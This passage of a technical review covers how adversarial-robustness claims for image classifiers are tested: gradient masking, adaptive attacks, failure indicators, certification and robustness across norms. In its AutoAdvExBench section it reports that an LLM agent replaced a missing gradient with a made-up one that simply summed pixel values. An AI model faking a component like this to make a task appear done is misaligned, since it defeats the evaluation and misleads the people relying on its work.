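In 2025, Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, a tool that computes correct gradients through the whole diffusion process. Talluri reports that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification collapsed once Kassis and colleagues used these gradients and properly accounted for the randomness. A separate study, DiffHammer, confirmed the finding.

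Randomness can inflate measured accuracy because many evaluations purify each altered image only once. Suppose the model misclassifies an altered image on 30% of runs. A single run has a 70% chance of counting that image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one error. Taking a majority vote over many runs would block this strategy, but Kassis and colleagues broke the majority-vote versions as well.

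### Compression-based purification

Räber and colleagues studied a faster kind of purifier, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. They used several compression models with standard ImageNet classifiers.

With the compression model Hyperprior, accuracy after 400 steps of PGD with a limit of 4/255 was 78.9%, practically the same as on unaltered images. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers gave the same result, so the gradient had been useless to the attacker. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the compression and used its gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Members of the same group had reported earlier that year that repeated compression was promising, but Räber and colleagues attribute most of its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

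Compression models that produce realistic images were harder to attack. A realistic reconstruction resembles a natural photograph, with plausible invented detail replacing what compression removed. The CRDR model's realism is adjustable, so Räber and colleagues could compare two settings.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
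| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

The high setting also classifies more unaltered images correctly (62% vs. 46%), but this explains only part of its advantage. At 4/255 and 400 steps, it keeps 31% of its original accuracy, compared with 17% for the low setting.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a model harder to attack for reasons other than gradient masking. The loss around an image was about equally uneven at both realism settings, so realism did not seem to add masking. But the loss was about six times more uneven than for the classifier alone, and they acknowledge that both settings may mask gradients to some extent. Accuracy also kept falling as they added attack steps, and their main comparison of attacks used only ten, which nearly doubles the apparent robustness at 4/255.

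The results on diffusion models are a further reason for doubt. Räber and colleagues expect diffusion-based methods to be especially realistic and write that continued failure to break them would be a promising sign, but Kassis and colleagues report breaking diffusion-based purifiers. This does not refute the claim about CRDR, which works differently and isn't random, but it shows that realistic reconstructions are not enough to make a defence robust. Adding CRDR also lowered the accuracy of each of the 11 leading models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

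In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed another defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", which combines predictions from several versions of an image at different scales. Räber and colleagues cite a 2025 re-evaluation of it by Zhang and colleagues among the studies in which defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Adversarial training and the leaderboard

Adversarial training has held up best under stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported more than 40% for a smaller network at nearly the same limit, 8/255. The adversarially trained teacher network in the 2026 study by Melis and colleagues kept 42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because these are different networks, the figures don't measure how far any one model's accuracy fell under stronger attacks. Still, none of the three fell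 to near zero, as most other defences did.

More robust models have since appeared. For example, one CIFAR-10 model had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack in tests by Scionis and colleagues. Without certificates, these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and researchers disagree about how far to trust such a ranking. Talluri lists this as an open contradiction because attacks outside the set can change the order of the models. But for input changes measured in the L-infinity norm, the alternative attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled gave nearly the same average accuracy as AutoAttack. The disagreement is therefore more about which input changes a ranking should cover than about AutoAttack missing many errors in the norm it tests.

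Some broken defences may also have produced small real gains. Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random deletion and reconstruction and attacked the remaining classifier, which had only had ordinary training on reconstructed images. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10% at 8/255. They think such training may make a network slightly more robust.

### Zero robust accuracy does not mean zero gain

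A fall in robust accuracy to 0% at one limit disproves the published accuracy, but the defence may still have increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose every image is 0.009 from its nearest adversarial example, which is about the average L-infinity distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If a defence triples this distance to 0.027, robust accuracy at a limit of 0.031 is still 0%, so a test at that limit alone shows no benefit.

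Accuracy at a single limit can also exaggerate a gain. If a defence increases every image's distance to its nearest adversarial example from 0.030 to 0.032, robust accuracy at 0.031 rises from 0% to 100%, though the distance grows by only 7%. A re-evaluation has to report either distances or accuracy at many limits to show how much of a gain was real. Athalye and colleagues did this for thermometer encoding. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was only 1% at 0.015, no better than a standard model's. Most of the other re-measured accuracies above are for a single limit, so the size of any remaining gain is unknown.

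### How re-evaluators choose their targets

The 94% failure rate (30 of 32 methods) may not hold for all defences, because researchers who set out to break a single defence usually choose one they expect to break, and a failed attempt is harder to publish. Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net partly because it resembled defences that others had already broken.

The three large studies are less affected by this than individual attacks. Athalye and colleagues covered every defence of a certain kind at one ICLR conference, and Carlini and Wagner covered the earliest papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence from each group of similar ones, to illustrate different ideas, and published all their results, including those for a defence they had expected to survive. But these studies mostly cover new ideas, because conferences favour novelty, and they include few variants of adversarial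 training. The samples are also small. If the nine ICLR defences were a random sample of similar ones, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from 40% to 97%.

A defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously tried to break it. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences they tested, and they argue that researchers can't automate the design of adaptive attacks. Re-evaluating a defence therefore takes expert work, and most published defences are never re-evaluated.

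## Which tests separate a real gain from an illusory one?

A tester can catch many false gains without designing a new attack, because a failing attack often produces results that a working attack could not. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this in 2018. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded them into a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Each item would have exposed a flaw in at least one earlier evaluation. They warn that a useless defence can pass every check, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not meet them all.

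### Five checks on an attack

An iterative attack should find more errors than a single-step one, because many small steps can follow a curved loss. If PGD finds fewer errors than FGSM, it has probably got stuck. A masked model can still pass this test. On the two-pixel network that is flat almost up to its decision boundary, FGSM never finds an error and PGD with random starts finds a few, so PGD beats FGSM even though it misses most errors. A sound model can also fail the test if the attack's settings are wrong. On the undefended two-pixel network, FGSM with a limit of 0.125 reaches the error, but five PGD steps of 0.02 from the original image stop short of it at 0.1.

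Attacks with full access to the model should beat attacks without it, since an attacker with full access can also run any attack that needs less. The original results for thermometer encoding contained evidence of masking, because a gradient-based attack left 80% accuracy while images made to fool a different model left only 67%. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends comparing attacks image by image. Suppose PGD finds errors on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and an attack that sees only labels finds them on images 41 to 80. PGD finds more errors in total, 60 against 40, but it misses 20 that the other attack finds.

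A model that masks its gradients passes this check if it stops both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, as randomised models often did in 2019. The check can also fail a sound model when PGD happens to miss adversarial examples, as it did on many images in the tests by Tjeng and colleagues. If a gradient-free attack had found some of those examples, the check would have suggested masking, even though a verifier had established exactly how robust the networks were.

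An attack's success rate should never fall as the perturbation limit ε grows, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%. A finite limit is often enough for this test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, and a classifier without randomness must then give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that limit is at most 10%.

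The nearly flat two-pixel network comes close to passing this check too. With one random start per attempt, PGD succeeds about 1% of the time at ε = 0.13, 50% at 0.24 and 97% at 1. The success rate rises as it should, but a tester who took the curve's midpoint as the distance would report 0.24, almost twice the true 0.125. Conversely, an attack may get stuck at large limits and work well at small ones, because a large limit lets it enter regions that a small one excludes.

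More steps and restarts should eventually stop helping the attack, so the 2019 guide suggests doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. PGD passes this test immediately on a network whose loss is flat, because it never moves. On a sound model with a curved loss, extra restarts may keep finding an occasional error. Any remaining decline in measured robustness matters only if it is large enough to affect the claimed gain.

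Finally, the gradient should agree with finite differences. The tester changes one pixel slightly and divides the change in loss by the size of the step. If the result differs from the software's gradient, the backward pass may be wrong. On a flat network both values are zero, so the masked model passes. The defence that rounds pixels to the nearest 0.05 also passes if the step is tiny. With a step of 0.03, however, the pixel rounds up to 0.05 and the margin falls by 0.1, so the measured slope is about −3.3 while the software's gradient is zero.

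A sound model can fail the test if the step is too small. On the undefended two-pixel network, a step of 10⁻⁹ changes the margin by less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero instead of −2. A ReLU that switches within the step can also cause a mismatch. Some gradient-free attacks, such as ZOO, use only slopes estimated this way, but they still perform poorly when the loss is hard to optimise.

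### Designing an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed against the finished defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues liken this last attack to a final measurement on test data. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen evaluations by reading the defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail, then tested those ideas. They found that designers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

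Suppose a defence keeps the undefended two-pixel network, with margin 0.5 − 2s, but rejects any image whose margin lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops on the decision boundary at (0.125, 0.125), where the margin is zero, so the defence rejects that image however long the attack runs.

The attacker first identifies what the defence relies on, which here is that attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The attacker then chooses a loss that tracks success, which Tramèr and colleagues call a consistent loss. Replacing the penalty max(margin, 0) with max(margin + 0.1, 0) makes the loss consistent, because the new penalty is zero exactly when the network is wrong and the detector accepts the image. The designers' attack on asymmetrical adversarial training used a loss that was not consistent.

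The attack should also be as simple as possible. Tramèr and colleagues start with plain gradient descent and add complexity only when it fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. Here, one penalty covers both the classifier and the detector, so there are no separate terms to balance. Finally, the attacker checks that the optimisation succeeded. The new attack stops at (0.15, 0.15), and the rule for flat boundaries confirms that the minimum distance is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The detector's true gain is 1.2, even though the original attack never succeeded.

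Real networks have no such formula, so the 2019 guide recommends controls. The attack should succeed on the same model without the defence, on defences that others have already broken, and on models built to be weak. For a randomised defence, it should also succeed when the tester fixes the random choices.

Some defences require an attack with a different objective. If a detector examines a network's inner layers, the attacker can pick an ordinary image of another class and alter the original image until its inner-layer values match that image's, which leaves the detector little to distinguish the two. If the gradients are still poor, an attack that uses only scores or labels may optimise the same objective better.

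### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six measurements that a program can make automatically.

| Indicator | Triggers when | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 differs by at least 10% on average | average over random points or runs |
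| Silent success | the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a correctly classified image | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still improve the best loss by at least 1% of its range | more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails with no limit on the change | a different loss |

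Silent success came from a bug in the four most widely used attack libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last image they reached, even if an earlier one was adversarial.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Others had already shown that the original evaluations of most of these defences were wrong. The last column of the table gives the better result from two versions of APGD, run without any fixes.

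| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original accuracy | After fixes | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradients, unconstrained | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable, silent, incomplete, unconstrained | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | unstable, silent, incomplete | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete, unconstrained | 48% | 0% | 0% |
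| One detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | incomplete, unconstrained | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | gradients, transfer | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete, unconstrained | 75% | 3% | 2% |

The indicators were most useful where a standard attack was not enough, as with JPEG compression. They also showed when a stronger attack was possible. The improved attack on k-Winners-Take-All reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% but still triggered two indicators, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that accuracy to 0%.

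An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%, triggered none of the indicators. But six other published models all triggered the unconstrained indicator under APGD. With no limit on the change to the image, APGD failed on two to five of ten images for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. These failures show that APGD can get stuck on these models, but it may still have found nearly every error within the tested limit of 8/255.

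The experiment does not show how often the indicators would miss a new kind of failure, because most of the failures it tested were already known. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator triggers, and that two of the fixes, attacking the full defence and finding a better loss, are hard to automate.

### How much can software do?

Some existing tools give automatic warnings. AutoAttack alerts the user to randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if the gradient-free Square attack finds more errors than gradient-based attacks. Adaptive AutoAttack searches over attack settings and loss functions. According to Pintor and colleagues, it beats AutoAttack by some margin but takes much more computation.

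Language models may be able to do more of the work of designing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents built on these models can break defences without help. It has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed L-infinity limit. The benchmark then runs the defence on the altered images and counts it as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the originals.

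The agents worked through four stages. Of the 51 published defences, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. In one case, it replaced a missing gradient with a made-up one that just added up the pixel values. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks, so many failures had nothing to do with robustness.

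The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports better results. Their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the published ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, compared with 75% and 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models tested date from mid-2025, so these results may understate what current agents can do.

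Some of the remaining 63% may be robust enough that no attack could meet the criterion, so an agent's failure to break them does not necessarily show a lack of ability. For example, the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy at 8/255 that is about two-thirds of its accuracy on unaltered images, so no attack within that limit could halve its accuracy. The criterion also counts a defence as broken if it keeps 40% of its accuracy, though such a defence may be far more robust than an undefended model.

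Auto-ART, the software that Talluri describes in his 2026 review, combines more than 50 attacks with a quick screening stage. One part of the screening checks for gradient masking. Another computes a score from how well a network separates the classes in its inner layers, which is about 30 times faster than running PGD.

Talluri reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations that the screening flagged, but this is not the share of masked models that it caught. He also reports a rank correlation of at least 0.81 between the score and full AutoAttack results, so the two ordered up to about one in ten pairs of models differently. The score is not a bound on distance, and the study that proposed it tested only convolutional networks. These are one independent researcher's results for his own software, so they need replication.

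Automated attacks are therefore already good enough to reject many defences without an expert. An agent's successful attack is as valid as a person's, because anyone can check the images. But an agent's failure is little evidence that a defence works, especially if the agent could not run the code, so anyone arguing that a defence works still needs experts to try to break it. The agents' results do weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

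### A protocol for a new defence

Suppose the designers of a new training method claim that it triples the L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example. Before testing, they should state the norm, the limits, the attacker's knowledge and the size of the claimed gain. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody can properly test a claim without these details.

The designers then train ten pairs of networks small enough to verify. The networks in each pair share an architecture, training data and random seed, and differ only in the defence. The designers choose 100 test images in advance and run a complete verifier on each image for all 20 networks. They keep both bounds for every image, including those where the verifier timed out, and record a distance of zero for misclassified images. Suppose the averages are as follows.

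| Network | Certified distance | Upper bound from the verifier | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Defended | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.210 |

The measured gain is 0.210/0.052, or 4.0, but the true gain lies between 0.120/0.050 and 0.150/0.047, which is 2.4 to 3.2. The defence works, and a threefold gain is possible but unproven. The attack overestimates the distance by a factor of at most 1.11 on the undefended networks and at least 1.4 on the defended ones, so it exaggerates the gain. The designers should improve the attack until the distance it finds on the defended networks is close to 0.150 before using it on large networks.

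At full scale, they run the five checks and the indicators, then several adaptive attacks, including at least one that uses no gradients. For each image they keep the closest adversarial example that any attack found, and they publish the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. They release the code and the trained models, which saves other researchers a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied in 2018 as evaluating them.

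| Step | What it can establish | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attack undefended and deliberately weak models | that the attack works on models with known errors | nothing; a failure means the attack needs fixing |
| Verify the paired small networks | a range for the true gain on these networks and images | the top of the range is below the claimed gain |
| Repeat with ten seeds | that the gain exceeds variation between training runs | the gain disappears in many of the pairs |
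| Compare attack distances with the verifier's bounds | how much attack error inflates the measured gain | attack error explains most of the gain |
| Run adaptive attacks at full scale | an upper bound on the defended model's distances | robust accuracy falls below the published figure, or the measured gain falls to about 1 |

Only the verification step can prove a gain. If a defence fails this step, the claim is false for small networks, but the networks may have been too small for the method, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest models were for adversarial training.

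Full-scale attacks can directly refute a claim about robust accuracy. A gain in distance is harder to refute. If the measured gain falls to 1, the measurements no longer support the defence, but a better attack might shorten the undefended distance and so reveal a gain after all. A strict refutation requires an attack distance on the defended model that is below the undefended model's certified distance.

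### Defences that a verifier cannot handle

Defences that change only the training, such as adversarial training and distillation, leave an ordinary network that a verifier can check. A verifier can also handle some added components. Rounding can be encoded in a mixed-integer program, because a rounded pixel is a whole number of steps, and a detector adds one more condition that an adversarial example must meet.

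Randomised defences cannot be verified directly, because they have no single function to verify. Fixing the random choices verifies only one version of the network. In the two-pixel network that tosses a coin, the minimum distance is 0.1 for either outcome, but an image has to be 0.125 away to fool the network on every run. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, is an exception because it has its own certificates for L2 changes.

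Iterative defences, such as diffusion-based purifiers, are usually too large to verify. A verifier would have to treat each pass through the loop as a new set of layers, so 150 passes through a network with 5,000 ReLUs would count as 750,000 ReLUs. Many of these purifiers are also random. Designers can sometimes verify a version with only a few passes and no randomness, but the result doesn't carry over to the full defence, so the only evidence for a gain comes from attacks.

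## Does a greater distance make a model safer from other changes?

As the two-pixel example showed, a defence can increase the distance in one norm and not in another, and such differences can be greater in larger images. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.3 stays within an L-infinity limit of 0.3, but the change has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. Turning a single black pixel white exceeds that limit, although the change has an L2 length of only 1. Adversarial training within the limit therefore covers some changes with a large L2 length and leaves out some with a small one.

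A proof in one norm does carry over to another, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. For a 784-pixel image, the L2 length of a change is between 1 and 28 times its L-infinity size. A certified L-infinity distance of 0.3 therefore guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.3, and a certified L2 distance of 2 guarantees an L-infinity distance of 2/28, or 0.07. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), attacks needed a median change of 1.1 in L2 and 0.08 in L-infinity to fool an ordinary network. Both converted guarantees are below these medians, so neither would show an improvement over that network.

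### One network attacked in three norms

Schott and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They ran many attacks on each image and kept the misclassified version closest to the original. They measured distance in L-infinity, L2 and L0, which is the number of changed pixels.

| Norm | Median attack distance, ordinary network | Median attack distance, L-infinity-trained network | Measured gain |
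|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.08 | 0.34 | 4.3 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| L0 | 9 pixels | 4 pixels | 0.4 |

The L-infinity distance more than quadrupled, but the L2 distance hardly rose, and the defended network was easier to fool than the ordinary one by changing a few pixels. A better L0 attack on the ordinary network might narrow the gap in the last row. But with 12 changed pixels, the attacks fooled the defended network on every image, while the ordinary network still classified 19% correctly.

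With the L2 version of PGD, the median distance to an adversarial example was 1.1 on the ordinary network and 4.8 on the defended one, an apparent 4.4-fold gain. Schott and colleagues point out that Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5. But the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label, found errors on the defended network at a median distance of 1.4, so most of the apparent gain came from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

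### True weakness and masked gradients

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained where this attack error comes from. They trained their own MNIST network against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, then attacked 1,000 test images with an L1 limit of 10 and an L2 limit of 2. SLIDE is their L1 version of PGD, and the Pointwise Attack uses only the network's predicted labels. The table gives robust accuracy.

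| Attack | Uses gradients? | Ordinary network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, SLIDE | yes | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1, Pointwise | no | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| L1, best attack on each image | – | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| L2, PGD | yes | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | yes | 10.4% | 78.4% |
| L2, Boundary | no | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| L2, best attack on each image | – | 8.5% | 11.3% |

L-infinity training hardly changed robust accuracy in L1 and L2 when the gradient-based and label-based attacks were combined. The training would seem to protect against L1 and L2 changes if tested only with gradient-based attacks, and to do harm if tested only with label-based ones.

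The cause is in the network's first layer, which learned filters of the form ReLU(α·(x − 0.3)), where x is a pixel value and α a positive weight. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and a change of up to 0.3 cannot switch such a filter on, so the increase in L-infinity distance is real. In L1 and L2, the filter masks the gradient. An attacker can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, but the filter's gradient at 0 is zero, so it does not show a gradient-based attack which pixels to change.

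Because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, a much simpler defence has a similar effect. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Its median L-infinity distance was also 0.34, but its median L2 distance was 0.9, below that of the network without rounding.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, had already questioned the L-infinity limit. They made adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tried them on the defended one. Without the limit of 0.3, an attack that penalises both L1 and L2 length fooled the defended network on 99.6% of images, with changes of average L2 length 5.8. PGD needed changes of average L2 length 13.3 for a similar success rate. Sharma and Chen argue that their changes are also less visible, but they judged this from examples and did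 not test it on other people.

Some protection carries over on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and another against L1 changes of up to 2000/255, or about 7.8. The L-infinity-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 16.4% under L1 attacks. The L1-trained network kept 66.2% under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% under both. The gradient-based L1 attacks were more effective than the label-based one, so there was no sign of the masking seen on MNIST.

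### Training against several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train against all the norms together. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this on MNIST. One trains on the adversarial examples from every attack, and the other trains only on the example with the highest loss for each image. In the table, an image counts as robust in the "all three" column only if the attacks in every norm fail on it.

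| Training attacks | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 38.2% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| All, every example | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% | 63.0% |
| All, worst example | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 63.4% |

Training on all three norms helps a great deal, but lowers accuracy in each. If one network could match the best specialist in every norm, up to 71.8% of images could be classified correctly under all the attacks. The better of the two combined methods reached 52.4%.

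Masking is part of the cause. Both combined networks again learned the threshold filters, which weakened the L1 and L2 attacks used in training. Networks trained only on L1 or L2 did not learn such filters, even though the filters would have lowered their training loss. The L-infinity-trained network scored 78.1% under L2 PGD, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained on that attack. L2 training gave real robustness because the optimiser happened not to find the masked solution, which would have scored better.

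*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might further lower the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh report, though their paper lists 40 restarts for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10.

Part of the conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh construct a task with two classes, positive and negative, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class, while each weak feature leans only slightly towards it. A small L-infinity change can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class, and an L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature.

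An attacker can shift the weak features of a positive input, or flip the strong feature of a negative one. Either way, the strong feature then points to "positive" and the weak ones to "negative", so no classifier can tell the two inputs apart. Any label is wrong for one of them, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 100%. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complicated, so this does not prove that image classifiers face the same limit.

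Robustness to each kind of change separately also doesn't guarantee robustness to a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. When an attacker could use only one kind at a time, the MNIST network kept 83.8% accuracy. When the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each, accuracy fell to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

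### Average and worst-case robustness

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included changes of colour, spatial distortions and changes based on JPEG compression. Defences had made progress on average, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.

The worst case depends on which attacks are in the set, and a strong enough attack defeats any model. Dai and colleagues therefore also divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model achieves under that attack, which they estimate with adversarial training. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under one attack, where the best is 80%, and 5% under another, where the best is 50%. Its scores are 75 and 10 out of 100, which average 42.5, but an attacker who can choose will use the attack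 where the model scores 10.

Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. The average is informative if attacks arrive at random, but the worst case matters when an attacker picks the most effective one.

### A higher mean with more vulnerable images

Even within one norm, and with exact distances, the average distance can rise while the distance for some images falls. Suppose ten images all start at a distance of 0.10. A defence increases the distance to 0.30 for six of them and reduces it to 0.05 for the other four.

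| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.08 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.20 | 0% | 60% |

The defence doubles the mean distance, but it also lets an attacker limited to changes of 0.08 fool the model on four images, up from none. At a limit of 0.20, the defence clearly helps. The robust accuracy curves with and without the defence cross, so whether it helps depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

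The curves of real models also cross, as Risse and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with their own Binary ABS model, which rounds the pixels, builds a model of how each digit looks, and picks the digit that best explains the image. At a limit of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 88% accuracy and Binary ABS had 77%. At 0.35, Binary ABS was more accurate, and its median distance was also greater, at 0.44 against 0.34. The network of Mądry and colleagues was trained at the limit of 0.3, so a test at that limit alone favours it.

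Dai and colleagues compute a stability constant to show how suddenly a model's robustness ends. The constant is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength, measured close to the attacks used in training. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% at an L2 limit of 0.50 to 60% at 0.51, the constant is at least 0.10/0.01, or 10.

### When the model should change its answer

Under the minimum-distance measure, every change of label is an error, which makes sense only while the altered image still shows the same thing. Suppose changing a handwritten 3 by 0.25 per pixel turns it into what people read as a 5. If a model's minimum distance for that image is 0.35, the model still labels the altered image a 3, which is wrong but counts as robustness.

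In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an image an invariance adversarial example. To make one automatically, they searched MNIST for a digit of another class that closely matched the original after small rotations and shifts, then changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels given to an image were the same new digit.

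| Limit on the change | Method | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |
| L0, about 25 pixels | automatic | 55% |

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often models agreed with the new human labels. On the automatic examples at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 never did. On the L0 examples, the ordinary network agreed 80% of the time, and every defended model agreed less than 60% of the time. The comparison at 0.3 uses few images, because people relabelled only about a fifth of the automatic examples. But when the researchers trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

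A certificate does not protect against this problem. One MNIST model came with a proof that it keeps the correct original label on 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63%. On the examples altered by hand, it matched on 12%. The proof is correct, but it also guarantees that the model keeps the original label on some images where the change has made that label wrong.

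Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this fault, because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. The images are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so a network can rely on features that predict the label in MNIST but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to the image do not alter that number. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting the training images, but the labels from networks trained against large changes still matched people's labels less often than an ordinary network's did.

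The limits commonly used for photographs are further from this danger. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. On MNIST, the fourfold gain of 2017 raised the average distance only to 0.165, where most digits probably still look the same. Beyond 0.3, increasing the distance is no longer clearly an improvement.

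When an image is ambiguous from the start, even a small distance may not indicate a fault. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues looked at adversarial examples that alpha-beta-CROWN had found within 0.03 of the originals. In one case, the network changed its answer from 0 to 6 on a digit that resembles both. They checked the results for one MNIST network by hand and judged the new label reasonable in 79 of 695 cases, or 11%. (They report 12.86%, which does not match their counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network, the share was about 6%.

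Afzal and colleagues then used a group of other classifiers to list the plausible labels for each original image, and searched only for changes that led to a label outside that list. This reduced the share of doubtful errors on the MNIST networks to about 3%. Under this test, a defence doesn't score better for preventing a switch between two plausible labels, though the quality of the list depends on the classifiers that produce it.

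A better distance between images would address both problems. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list several alternatives to the usual norms, such as measures of how visible a change is and Wasserstein distances, which reflect how far brightness has to move across the image. But no simple formula is likely to match human judgement completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify an image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

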